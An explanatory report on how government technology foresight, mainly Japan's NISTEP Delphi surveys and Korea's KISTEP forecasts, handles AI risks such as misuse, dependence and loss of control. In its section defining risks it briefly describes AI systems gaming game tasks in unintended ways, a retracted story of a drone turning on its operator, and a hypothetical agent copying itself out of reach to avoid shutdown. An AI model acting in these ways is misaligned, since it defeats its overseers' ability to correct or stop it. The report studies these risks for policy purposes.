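# How government technology foresight treats the risks and safety of AI

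## What government technology foresight is and which AI risks it could cover

Government technology foresight is the organised study of possible futures in science and technology, which governments commission to inform current decisions. It usually covers the next ten to thirty years. Some exercises are questionnaires sent to large numbers of researchers. Others are trend reports from defence ministries and intelligence agencies, or workshops in which officials describe several versions of the world in, say, 2040 and test their policies against each.

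Some foresight work now focuses on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares and coordinates policy, runs an Expert Group on AI Futures and reports that many experts worry about misuse and about whether increasingly general AI systems will stay safe and in line with human values. Ordinary national foresight exercises cover everything from farming to transport, and whether they address these worries depends a good deal on what governments designed them to do.

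### What governments want from foresight

Japan has the oldest of the regular national foresight programmes. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) describes a government that was catching up with the industrialised countries, saw no strategic vision for science and technology at home, and wanted researchers, officials and firms to share one. Firms did most of the research and development, so the survey was meant to guide them and had no explicit role in public policy. Ministries did act on it at times. In 1972, for example, they gave companies a clear signal to bet on the fax machine. The format also suited the experts who took part, because they could settle differences of judgement on paper without confronting each other.

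The Japanese aims have since become more official. Okamura (岡村, 2024), in *個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創*, a slide deck on the latest survey, says the survey is meant to supply evidence for the government's science, technology and innovation plans and to give ministries, funders, universities and industry a platform for discussing the future. In Britain, the Government Office for Science tells civil servants in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) that foresight can show where research is missing, build consensus, bring difficult trade-offs into the open and make a strategy adaptable enough to survive changed conditions.

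These aims partly conflict. An exercise meant to give a country a shared picture will favour the views most experts hold, whereas preparedness may depend on a worry that only a few of them have. The search for research priorities also tilts the work toward benefits. Ben Martin's 1995 definition gives the aim as identifying strategic research areas and the technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits", and it doesn't mention harm. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, describe this usage as increasingly common since 1992. One sentence is not enough to support a whole argument, and an older definition, by Coates in 1985, leaves more room for harm because it holds that looking ahead should make policy more flexible and more robust as circumstances change. But Martin's wording fairly describes what many research ministries were paying for.

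### Forecasts, strategies and technology assessments

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, usually with a date or a probability. Most forecasting models extend past trends. According to the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), these models assume that the overall system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable the further ahead they project. Foresight considers several outcomes and allows for changes in the system itself. For example, the OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* describes 25 hypothetical disruptions for 2030 to 2050, which the OECD says are not predictions.

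In practice, foresight and forecasting overlap. Japanese originally had one word, *yosoku*, for both, and the official English name of Japan's survey changed to "foresight" only with the eighth round. The national surveys also contain many forecasts, because experts give a year for each technology on the list. Cuhls nonetheless calls it nonsense to evaluate a survey directly by its predictions, and with good reason. A government may read about a development, change its mind about the priority and stop supporting it, and the prediction then fails because the survey worked. A warning can fail as a prediction in the same way if somebody heeds it. Forecasts with dates can still be checked, however, and the Japanese organisers do check them. Experts judged about two-thirds of the topics in the first four surveys at least partly realised.

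A strategy commits money, people and legal powers to a course of action. Foresight comes earlier. Cuhls calls it "not planning, but a step on the way to planning". This difference matters for risks because officials are free to ignore a danger even when a foresight exercise has described it accurately.

Technology assessment is the field closest to foresight. Assessors start from a technology and study its benefits and harms, often for a parliament or a ministry. Foresight began within technology assessment, as Cuhls and colleagues recount, and researchers did many foresight studies under that name in the 1970s and early 1980s. A country that does both may reasonably leave the harms to its assessors, so if a foresight survey omits a risk, someone else in government may still have studied it.

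### The four main tools

A Delphi survey is a questionnaire that organisers put to the same experts at least twice. Before answering again, the experts see how the group answered, and some of them move toward the majority. They stay anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without repercussions. The Government Office for Science recommends a panel of 12 to 16 people and an open first question. Members offer about ten ideas each, pick their top ten from the pooled list, and then score roughly the top 40% for importance. In the big national surveys, committees of experts write the topics beforehand, each normally a technology or a social change. Respondents rate each topic and estimate the year by which it will come about, technically or in society. The median estimate is the topic's realisation date. Any member of a small panel can therefore raise a new risk in the first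 round, while a national survey generally includes a risk only if someone on a committee has already thought of it.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change, beyond the sources an organisation usually reads. In the British method, each scanner writes one short page a week about something new and why it could matter, so ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. The group then plots each signal on a grid by likelihood and impact. Scanners can pick up an odd result or a lone critic long before a survey panel would agree about it, but somebody still has to choose from the many signals they collect.

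A scenario describes one possible future, which officials use to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. A common method is to make two large uncertainties the axes of a grid and describe the four worlds that result. In the Government Office for Science's example, one axis runs from open nations to closed ones and the other from a UK that leads in innovation to one that follows. Officials then consider a policy in each world and decide whether it is robust, is redundant or needs changing. The choice of axes determines much of what they can find, and nothing in this example would prompt them to ask about an AI system that fails.

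Backcasting starts from a future the participants prefer. They list how it differs from the present, build a timeline back to today, separate the changes they control from those they can only influence, and finish with an action plan. Backcasting is the most likely of the four tools to produce a remedy, but because it starts from success, dangers tend to appear only as obstacles to it.

### How the national exercises spread

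Technology foresight grew out of American military research in the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, developed scenarios and the Delphi method. The United States produced only one broad Delphi study. Japan was the first country to conduct foresight regularly. Its government began its first national survey in 1969, published it in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years since.

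Elsewhere the method fell out of favour in the 1970s. Forecasters had missed the oil shock, and in 1975 Sackman published a harsh critique of how people used Delphi surveys. According to Cuhls, the Japanese instead concluded from the oil shock that if nobody can predict the future, information about it needs regular updating.

Interest revived after 1984, when Irvine and Martin published a comparison of foresight in several countries. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) then worked with the German Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research on Japan's fifth survey, in 1992, and Germany repeated that survey a year later. Okamura's chronology places the German Delphi and South Korea's first exercise in 1993, and the first British programme and the French Delphi in 1994. Almost thirty more countries had followed by 2006, including China in 1999 and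 Russia in 2004.

Countries borrowed questions along with the method. Japan and Germany still shared about 30% of their topics in the sixth survey, in 1997. The topics that one country's committees chose or overlooked could therefore affect what the other country's survey covered.

### The AI risks that an exercise could record

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and the risk is that this fails. In a much-repeated story from 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a drone that had learned to attack missile sites and turned on its own operator because the operator kept it from its targets. According to *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), the story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force retracted it a day later. Researchers have, however, seen the underlying problem for years in game environments, where AI systems have completed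 tasks in ways nobody wanted.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might decide to shut down an agent that manages its servers, only to find that the agent has copied itself to machines the company can't reach. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, and so can dependence, since people might hand over so much to an obedient system that switching it off would shut down hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert synthesis that governments requested after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, places loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability.

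Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave the example of synthetic audio and video used in automated phishing attacks. Biological misuse is a graver risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 expert statement from London that AI progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

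Unintended consequences are harms that nobody sought, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. They also include slow effects on work, trust or institutions. For example, junior members of a profession could fail to learn the job because AI does the tasks that juniors used to practise on.

Systemic or structural risk comes from the way AI changes the conditions under which people, firms and states act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran exactly as intended. Their AI example is data analysis good enough to track a rival's hidden missiles and submarines, which would give the rival a reason to strike early in a crisis even if no AI weapon were ever fired. Bengio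 and colleagues use "systemic" slightly differently, for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, so the two terms only partly overlap.

The categories overlap. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and their unit needed to impress a new chief executive. The accident therefore had a structural cause. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks structural, but a category that broad no longer helps distinguish one risk from another.

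A more useful question is which risks a given tool can identify. Experts can estimate when a technology will arrive, but the railway kind of harm begins after the technology is working. Kilian recommends scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight for this kind of harm. That seems right, though a scenario doesn't show how likely the harm is.

### Four questions for reading an exercise

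The authors of a foresight exercise can mention a risk and still do almost nothing with it. Four questions help to tell how far they went:

1. Do they name the risk?
2. Do they give it a date, a probability or a rating?
3. Do they attach a remedy?
4. Do they make anyone responsible?

The standard is fair to officials, since those who follow the British toolkit already fill in a grid of likelihood and impact, write an action plan and, in the exercise for building a shared vision, answer the question "Who will lead the process?" The standard's first question depends on scope, because a risk is omitted only if it falls within the exercise's subject and doesn't appear. Bengio and colleagues told readers that their 2026 edition doesn't cover bias, privacy and copyright, so leaving them out doesn't count as an omission.

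A hypothetical survey topic might read, "AI agents run a regional electricity grid without human operators, who can take back control within one minute." Experts might rate its importance at 80 out of 100 and expect it to work technically by 2034 and be in general use by 2038. When asked what the government should do, 60% of them might tick research funding, 35% regulation and 20% ELSI, the standard heading in research policy for ethical, legal and social issues.

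This topic only implies loss of control, through a clause about taking back control that a specialist would recognise but most other readers would take for a product feature. The dates show when the panel expects the grid and its override to work, but not how likely the override is to fail in 2040. The importance rating of 80 doesn't isolate the risk either, since it could reflect a hope for cheap power or a fear of blackouts. The ticks for remedies apply to the topic as a whole, so the 35% who chose regulation may have been thinking of electricity prices. The results also don't assign any task to a ministry, regulator or grid company.

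Rewording the topic would change most of these answers. If it read "Operators of an AI-run grid fail to regain control for more than an hour", the same experts could estimate the probability of the failure and choose measures against it. The fourth question would still be unanswered, because a survey panel cannot assign the job to anyone.

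## How Japan's expert surveys record AI risks

Japan's 2019 survey included a topic on how people and AI should live together. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019) lists it as topic 81 in the preliminary results for information and communication technology (ICT). In translation, the topic begins, "Society reaches a consensus on the relationship between machines (AI, robots) and people". A note in brackets lists what the consensus would involve: a new set of three laws for machines, progress on legislation, and a stable society and economy in which machines coexist cooperatively with people. The three laws presumably allude to Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, which forbid robots to harm humans.

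This topic probably came closer to AI risk in general than any other in the ICT field. It went through the same steps as the topics on optical fibre and farm robots, so its path from drafting to publication is a fair test of how the survey handles risks.

### How the panels write topics

According to MEXT, the ministry that oversees NISTEP, a committee of 11 people and seven field panels, with 74 members between them, wrote and selected the topics on the 2019 list. They started from the previous survey's list and added 895 research areas from NISTEP's map of science, 233 signals from its horizon scanning, 54 articles from its magazine and suggestions from workshops with academic societies. They also drew on keyword searches of research grants, press releases and the minutes of government councils. They ended up with 702 topics.

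Most of this material describes research already funded or published. The panels had to consider how their fields would develop, and a panel of engineers will mostly think of things to build.

The panels also had some influence over who answered. NISTEP's core respondents were specialists it had appointed to a standing network, and it added members of outside organisations, partly on the panels' recommendation. Across all fields, 67% of respondents worked at universities and 87% worked mainly in research and development.

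Experts could skip topics in their field. Of the 794 ICT respondents, 252 rated a topic on extracting information from ordinary text and conversation, while only 77 rated one on consensus between people and machines. Since 85% of all ICT respondents were mainly researchers and developers, probably few of the 77 were lawyers or ethicists.

### How NISTEP calculates importance

NISTEP asked the experts how important each topic was for Japan now, if the country was to have a desirable society in 30 years. They could answer "very high", "high", "neither", "low", "very low" or "don't know". NISTEP gives the five graded answers values from +2 to −2 and takes the average:

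score = (2 × very high + 1 × high + 0 × neither − 1 × low − 2 × very low) ÷ number of graded answers

The consensus topic scored 0.95. If all 77 respondents gave a graded answer, their points must have added up to 73, because 73 ÷ 77 is 0.948. Many different sets of answers would produce that total. Here are two invented ones:

| Answer | Value | Mostly agreed | Sharply split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | +2 | 25 | 48 |
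| High | +1 | 32 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Low | −1 | 5 | 8 |
| Very low | −2 | 2 | 9 |
| Total points | | 73 | 73 |
| Score | | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the split group, 48 people think the matter is of the highest importance and 17 think it is unimportant. A minister deciding how seriously to take a risk would want to know which of these groups had answered, but couldn't tell from an average.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), two NISTEP researchers, use a different scale in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, a paper on how AI has figured in the surveys since 1987. Their importance scores look like percentages. For 2019 they fit a simple conversion:

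new score = 100 × (old score + 2) ÷ 4

The farm technology topic that ranked first in the ICT field scored 1.57, which converts to 89.25 and rounds to 89. An AI system that takes over secretarial work goes from 0.92 to 73, and the consensus topic from 0.95 to 74. All ten ICT topics from 2019 that mention AI fit the formula after rounding, so it is almost certainly right for that year. On the converted scale, 50 means complete indifference and 75 means an average answer of "high", so a topic in the mid-70s was rated about "high" on average.

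It is less clear whether the formula holds for the 2025 survey. In *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, the science journalist Koiwai (小岩井, 2026) writes that the survey's importance index runs from 0 to 2 and that the highest score was 1.95. If the answers still carry whole-number values up to 2, an average of 1.95 means that at least 95% of the experts picked the top answer. The highest score in NISTEP's 2021 follow-up survey was 1.57. Experts rarely become that unanimous in a few years, so NISTEP may have changed the answer options or their values. Comparisons between 2019 and 2025 are therefore only approximate.

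### Competitiveness, dates and policy measures

The experts used the same five answers to rate Japan's international competitiveness. The consensus topic scored −0.08, almost exactly "neither". A country can lead the world in optical communications, where the experts gave Japan 0.82, but it is hard to say what being ahead would mean for a social consensus.

The experts also estimated dates for technical and social realisation. Technical realisation means that the technology performs as intended somewhere in the world, for example because a laboratory can see how to develop it, or that scientists have explained the principle behind it. Social realisation means that people in Japan can use the result as a product or service. For topics that aren't technologies, NISTEP told the experts to estimate when a system, an ethical norm or a social consensus would be in place. They chose a five-year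 period up to 2050, or one of "already realised", "2051 or later", "will not be realised" and "don't know". NISTEP published the median.

For the consensus topic, both medians were 2035. Most ICT topics have a gap of one to five years, because turning a prototype into a product normally takes time. The lack of a gap here suggests that the experts didn't see two separate events, and it is unclear what achieving a consensus technically but not socially would mean. The late date still suggests that they thought a consensus would be hard to achieve, since only one of the field's other topics, a quantum neural network, had an equally late technical date out of 107 in total.

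The experts then ticked the policy measures they thought necessary, once for each date and as many as they liked. These are the results for the consensus topic:

| Measure | For technical realisation | For social realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 68% | 71% |
| Ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) | 62% | 69% |
| Training and recruiting people | 61% | 60% |
| International cooperation and standards | 47% | 48% |
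| R&D funding / business subsidies | 44% | 32% |
| Research facilities / business conditions | 44% | 39% |
| Cooperation within Japan | 42% | 43% |
| Other | 4% | 5% |

No other topic in the ICT field drew as many ticks for ELSI. The experts rightly saw that money for engineers would not be enough, but the ticks are a fairly crude measure of their views. The panel had already written progress on legislation into the topic, so an expert who ticked "law" was partly agreeing with the question. The ticks don't show whether the experts had in mind liability for robot accidents, a licence for powerful AI systems or a ban on some of them. And 38% didn't tick ELSI for the technical stage, even though the topic is almost entirely about such issues.

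### Answering a second time

The first round ran from 20 February to 25 March 2019 and had 6,697 respondents, 5,352 of whom answered again in the second round in May and June. The published figures come from the second round.

Yokoo and Koshiba (横尾 and 小柴), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured how a second round changed experts' answers in the 2015 survey. Only the dates changed much. The median changed for about 20% of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and the spread of answers narrowed for about half of them, to around five years. Experts changed their answers most about social uptake and about things they expected late. The consensus topic is both social and late, so the second round may have affected its date of 2035 more than it affected most dates.

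In a 2015 paper, Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (横尾, 小柴 and 小笠原) recommend the Delphi method for long-range questions where experts have only their intuition to go on. That is a fair defence, and one number is easier to use than 77 scattered ones. But between rounds the experts receive only each other's answers and no new evidence, so a narrower spread means that they agree more and does not by itself show that their dates are accurate.

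Much of what the experts said is lost when other people use the results. A roadmap from the Engineering Academy of Japan (EAJ 2022) includes the consensus topic in a diagram of AI technologies, as a short label followed by "35", for 2035. Fully self-driving cars appear in the same diagram with "34". The diagram leaves out the new three laws, the legislation and the ticks for ELSI, so a hard political settlement looks like another technology due in the mid-2030s.

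### How many topics mention AI

Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the around 10,000 topics in the database of all NISTEP's surveys for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent, and found 122 matching topics. There were 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

These topics made up 0.6% of the whole survey in 2015, 4.1% of 702 topics in 2019, and 5.3% of about 836 in 2025. Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010, with a delay because the panels choose topics a few years before the results come out.

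However, the search misses many AI topics. In 2019 the ICT field listed 11 topics under the heading "Data science and AI", but only one, on standard development tools for AI software, contains the letters "AI". The others refer to machine learning, deep learning or image processing. So 29 is an undercount, and some of the growth since 2010 may only reflect panels writing "AI" where they once used a more specific term.

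Going by the short labels that Kishimoto and Tomizawa give them, none of the 43 topics from 1987 to 2005 is about harm from AI. Several use AI to protect people, as in safe take-off and landing for aircraft, which scored 89 in 1987, or collision avoidance for ships. Others reflect the hopes of their time, such as a "hybrid" brain made of living cells and microchips, or an AI chip that understands emotions, which scored 64, 59 and 49 in three consecutive surveys. For almost two decades, the panels asked experts about AI only as something that would be good to have, though they can't fairly be blamed for missing the dangers of systems that hardly existed.

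### Dangers in the 2019 survey

By 2019 the ICT list included several topics that a reader today would connect with AI risk, though in most of them the risk is only implied.

| Topic in 2019 | Respondents | Importance | Technical / social date | Law | ELSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation of text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 199 | 0.74 | 2027 / 2029 | 17% / 26% | 18% / 26% |
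| Analysis of how credible online information is | 70 | 1.04 | 2027 / 2029 | 31% / 47% | 31% / 37% |
| AI that improves its own ability to detect and remove malware | 64 | 1.14 | 2027 / 2029 | 28% / 41% | 16% / 22% |
| Theory of why deep learning works and generalises | 216 | 0.97 | 2028 / 2030 | 9% / 15% | 8% / 13% |
| AI automates most tasks and about 30% of the working generation do not work | 104 | 0.46 | 2032 / 2036 | 54% / 59% | 50% / 52% |

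The generation topic describes what people now call generative AI. The description also fits a tool for making fakes, yet only 18% of the experts thought that ethical, legal and social issues needed attention to get the technology working, and 26% to get it into use. Under another heading, a different group of experts rated a tool for checking whether online information is credible. Both groups gave the same dates, 2027 and 2029. The checker could be part of the answer to fakes, but the survey treated the two technologies as unconnected. It did not require experts to say what would happen if the fakes came first or if the checker never caught up with them.

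Deep learning theory also bears on safety, because an engineer who understands why a trained network behaves as it does can better predict when it will fail. The 216 experts rated it about as important as the consensus between people and machines, but they treated it as ordinary basic research, and 79% called for more trained people. That answer is reasonable, though a reader who searched the results for safety research would not find this topic.

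The topic on people out of work is the exception, because the panel described a social upheaval without attaching a remedy. This makes the result hard to interpret. A world where 30% of the working generation don't work could be disastrous or pleasant, depending on whether they have an income. The experts had to rate how important this was to a desirable society. Their score of 0.46, one of the lower ones in the field, may mean that they thought the problem minor, that they didn't want it to happen, or that they didn't believe it would. The policy question added to the ambiguity, because NISTEP asked for measures that would bring the topic about. An expert who ticked "law" might have wanted to protect the unemployed or to make automation easier.

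### The risk topics of 2025

The next survey was the first NISTEP drew up after ChatGPT's release. According to *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), NISTEP's invitation to experts, eight panels set about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and a second round with the same experts was planned for August and September. More than 4,700 experts gave their views. NISTEP added "AI" to the name of the ICT field and created an eighth field for social problems that cut across the others, which gave panels more room for topics other than devices. It published the results in May 2025 as Research Material 346.

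Kishimoto and Tomizawa list three topics that deal fairly directly with a danger from AI, as well as the consensus topic, which returned:

| Topic in 2025, by its short label | Importance (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Preventing the spread of disinformation | 85 |
| Social consensus between people and AI | 79 |
| Measures to respond to the singularity, the arrival of an AI that surpasses humans | 78 |
| AI that can explain its judgements and the grounds for them | 76 |

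The disinformation topic scored 85, level with AI support for policymaking and behind only two of that year's AI topics, which both scored 86. Kishimoto and Tomizawa's topic labels are loose, however. They also apply the disinformation label to a 2019 topic with a score of 79, but the only AI topic in the 2019 ICT list whose score converts to 79 is the malware detector. Their list of the most important topics does identify the topic scoring 85 as disinformation, so that figure is probably correct.

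The other scores are close to an average answer of "high", if the 2019 conversion still applies. But about half of the AI topics in 2025 scored 80 or more, including office counter services and travel apps that combine several kinds of transport. Explainable AI and the response to a superhuman AI both rank in the lower half of those AI topics.

The consensus topic rose from 74 to 79 between the two surveys, but most of that rise could come from general drift or a change in the index rather than growing concern about AI. Two other ICT topics that appeared in both surveys, on policymaking support and on software tools, each rose by four points.

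The experts rated a response to an AI that surpasses humans (78) about as important as a general-purpose AI better than human experts (79). Kishimoto and Tomizawa classify the general-purpose AI under secretarial services, alongside home doctors and personal trainers. The separate ratings don't show whether the experts wanted the response to come before the AI, and for this risk the order may matter more than anything else.

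### Why a danger becomes a remedy

All three new risk topics describe remedies. They concern stopping disinformation, explaining AI and responding to a superhuman system, rather than elections decided by fakes, decisions nobody understands or machines nobody can stop. The survey's definition of a topic left the panels little choice. NISTEP's *「第12回科学技術予測調査」（文部科学省科学技術・学術政策研究所）専門家アンケートへのご協力をお願いします* (2024), an appeal for respondents, defines a topic as a technological task, a way of solving a social problem or something similar whose realisation people look forward to by 2055. The Japanese word for "look forward to", *kitai*, covers both expecting and hoping, and one wouldn't use it of a catastrophe.

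The survey questions also lead panels to describe technologies that reduce risks rather than the risks themselves. Suppose a panel had proposed the topic "AI-generated disinformation decides a national election". The experts would have had to say how important this was for Japan, how far ahead Japan was in it, when it would be achieved and what the government should do to help. For all these questions to make sense, the panel would have to rewrite the topic as "technology that stops disinformation from spreading".

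NISTEP designed the survey to identify technologies and social systems that matter to Japan over the next 30 years or so and that the country should promote from now on, according to its slides *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024). NISTEP's summary of the 2019 survey says that around 2000, well before the present AI boom, the institute stopped deriving the future of society from technology and adopted a form of backcasting, working backward from the society people wanted. This approach treats dangers as obstacles to reaching that society.

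Listing the remedy instead of the risk has advantages. An entry on preventing the spread of disinformation, with a score of 85, a date and a list of measures, gives an official much of what they need to plan a research programme, whereas they already know that disinformation is dangerous. They can also compare the remedy with several hundred other proposals for the same budget. The format suits the respondents too, because engineers can reasonably guess when a detection tool will work but have no special knowledge of how likely a rigged election is.

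The drawback, as with the hypothetical topic on an AI-run power grid, is that nobody estimates how likely or severe the harm is. A date for the remedy is also of limited use without a date for the danger. For example, a tool that arrives in 2032 would be in time for the worst fakes if they come in 2035, but too late if they came in 2026.

The surveys are worst at recording dangers that have no known remedy. "Explainable AI" is at least a recognisable research goal, but "measures to respond" to an AI that surpasses humans could mean a treaty, an off switch, retraining for the unemployed or a committee. Experts who rate such a topic each interpret it differently. The label also doesn't mention loss of control, which is presumably part of what the panel had in mind.

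The change of wording shows most clearly in the topics about work. The 2019 topic on 30% of people not working converts to an importance of 62. The 2025 list has no AI topic with that label. *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査* (Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi [岡村, 小倉 and 黒木], 2025) gives in full the topic that appears instead: wide use of AI, robots and other advanced technologies creates new jobs, makes ways of working more varied and halves average working hours. The experts expect this in 2038, and its importance of 86 ties for the highest of any AI topic. Both topics assume that machines will do much of the work people do now, but the 2019 topic describes a large part of the population without work, while the 2025 topic describes new jobs and less work for everybody. The 24-point difference probably arose because the experts were rating a hope instead of a worry, not because their view of automation had changed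 by that much.

NISTEP could fix some of this by also asking how much harm would follow if a topic were not achieved in time. It would need to ask this only about the few dozen topics that are remedies for a problem, so it would add little to a questionnaire that is already long. Yokoo and Koshiba concluded from the 2015 survey that NISTEP should narrow down its questions if it wants experts to answer twice.

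### AI as a partner

The Delphi survey is one of four parts of the 2025 exercise, and the other parts could in principle record what it misses. Kurogi (黒木, 2025) describes one of them, horizon scanning, in *第12回科学技術予測調査*. NISTEP asked its network of experts three times between 2020 and 2023 which technologies they were watching, and collected more than 2,300 answers. AI came up especially often, and many of those who mentioned it worked outside computer science. From the second round on, experts could also enter a "sign", meaning a technology that may not be feasible but would change research, the economy or society if it were. Signs are a good way to find surprises, but they still had to be technologies, so an expert worried about an existing technology would have had to present the worry as a new one.

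Okamura and colleagues divided 46 researchers, business people and officials into four groups to develop 12 scenarios. The groups met in 14 workshops and took comments from eight specialists and 40 members of the public. Each group described one future in which growth continues, one in which existing systems collapse and one in which society changes deeply. The groups also looked for the points at which events could turn toward one outcome or another.

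Several of those turning points involve AI. In one group's collapse scenario, people depend on AI until they lose their creativity, but they avoid this if they treat AI as a partner in conversation. Another group asked whether sharing work with AI and robots would give people more breathing space. Across the groups, Okamura and colleagues identify two main challenges: a divided society, and whether people can live with AI and robots without damaging human creativity and autonomy. They expect the effects on people's inner lives to grow, and they call for more work on ELSI and responsible research.

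NISTEP did record dependence on AI as a serious danger. Dependence is a slow, unintended harm that would have been hard to capture in a survey topic. But the scenarios give it no probability, and the groups focused on how AI affects people's minds. The summary by Okamura and colleagues includes no case of someone using AI to attack others, or of an AI system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend.

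The name of the transformed society that the groups preferred translates roughly as "coexistence through blending and crossing boundaries". In it, people live alongside other species, AI and robots, and enjoy having more than one self. Robots do about 70% of the work and people do the rest, because society has chosen not to automate everything. Okamura and colleagues present this society as a step beyond the government's earlier, human-centred vision of the future. They also see companion robots as a Japanese strength.

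NISTEP made this the theme of its general report on the whole exercise, NISTEP Report 208, published on 6 March 2026. According to Koiwai, the report treats AI and robots as partners, on the same footing as living things and nature. NISTEP sets out four social changes that the future society needs and ten functions that science should provide. One function is helping people learn and grow together with others and AI. Another is helping people live in safety, security and health, with AI monitoring their health. NISTEP also wants technology that can gauge the well-being of many kinds of beings, including AI and robots.

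One proposal does amount to a safeguard. NISTEP suggests using AI and robots that stop short of full automation, deliberately leaving people something to do, to keep creativity and curiosity alive as AI advances. This could also improve safety, because people who still do part of a job are better placed to notice the machine's errors. But a designer pursuing NISTEP's stated goal would leave people the interesting tasks, which aren't necessarily the ones where a human check matters.

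Calling AI a "partner" encourages people to ask how to get along with it. That question is useful for a companion robot or a tutor, but less so for a system that someone has built to deceive or one that has to be switched off. The word also suggests goodwill on both sides, and alignment researchers are unsure whether AI systems have any.

For all the attention to AI in the vision, the experts' own priorities lay elsewhere. Koiwai lists the five topics with the highest importance in the 2025 survey:

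1. Reusing more of the resources that go into batteries (1.95)
2. Managing urban floods from bands of heavy rain and sudden downpours (1.89)
3. Detecting in advance that a river embankment is about to fail, and warning people (1.87)
4. Preventing intrusion into the control systems of infrastructure and cars, and into personal connected devices (1.85)
5. Forecasting weather and disaster risk in fine detail (1.81)

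None of the five topics is about AI. Four protect people from something, which shows that experts in this survey give a danger very high priority when they know it well and the remedy is concrete. Japan has long experience of floods, for example, and an embankment sensor is easy to picture. Intrusion into control systems is the topic closest to AI misuse, because attackers can use AI to find a way in, but the panel wrote it without mentioning AI.

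## Technology forecasts in Korea, China, Germany and Russia

South Korea repeats its national technology forecast every five years and, like Japan, relies mainly on a Delphi survey. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) conducts the forecast for the science ministry and also has a legal role in technology impact assessment. Korea is therefore a good place to examine whether technology forecasters learn from the people who study technologies' harms.

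China, Germany and Russia also run national exercises, but their latest forecasts have not been researched for this report, nor have the reports of TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. The comparison below covers only Korean exercises, so it is not evidence about whether the other three governments overlook AI risks or deal with them well.

### From social trends to technologies

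Only scientists and engineers took part in the first Korean forecast, in the early 1990s, and the government wanted it to help bring Korean science up to the level of the G7 countries. The third forecast also included policymakers, social scientists and members of the public, according to Liang (梁曉昀) of National Taiwan University. The organisers now identify social trends first and then look for technologies that respond to them. The fourth report, *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), which looks ahead to 2035, therefore begins its account of future society with the choice of megatrends, meaning large, slow changes such as ageing.

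Identifying trends before technologies lets a panel include worries about AI that would have no place in a list of technologies. For example, a panel could record growing distrust of online information as a trend before anyone had proposed a device to deal with it. The panel would then look for a technology that addresses the trend and would probably propose a detection tool, much as happened with disinformation in Japan. But a reader could still find the original worry in the chapter on trends.

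The government also routinely uses the forecast in its Science and Technology Basic Plan, the country's top-level plan for research. It used the third forecast for the second plan, the fourth for the third plan, and the fifth, which covers 2016 to 2040, for the 2018 to 2022 plan.

### Dates for mass use

In the fifth forecast, KISTEP added an estimate of each technology's tipping point, the time when it starts to spread rapidly through society. The foreword to *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* ("The moment technology changes the world", 2017), a book for the general public, explains that this is when ordinary people take up something that only researchers and early adopters had used. It adds that few earlier studies had concentrated on the timing of this spread, and that a named technology with a reference date would give people an important clue for preparing. The sixth forecast, in 2022, also used tipping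 points and identified technologies likely to have large social and economic effects after passing them.

For slow, unintended harms, it is more useful to forecast the tipping point than the first working prototype. Junior lawyers' training, for example, begins to suffer when most firms have bought software that drafts contracts, and a ministry that knows roughly when this will happen can change legal education beforehand.

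The tipping point is too late a deadline for safeguards against misuse. A fraudster who wants to clone a voice needs only one working tool and doesn't have to wait until the public has it. Loss of control could also come before mass use, since a developer might lose control of a system it hasn't yet sold. If an official used the tipping point as the deadline for all safeguards, the ones against fraud would come years late, even though those that concern lawyers would be ready in time.

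The dates are also uncertain. Ahn (2022), in *Analysis on Results and Changes in Recent Forecasting of Earthquake and Space*, compared Korean and Japanese forecasts in two fields and found that the expected dates of technical realisation became 4 to 10 years later between the 2015 and 2019 Japanese surveys. The surveys were only four years apart, so the experts thought the technologies were at least as far away as before. AI could easily arrive sooner than forecast instead, and safeguards timed to the forecast would then come too late.

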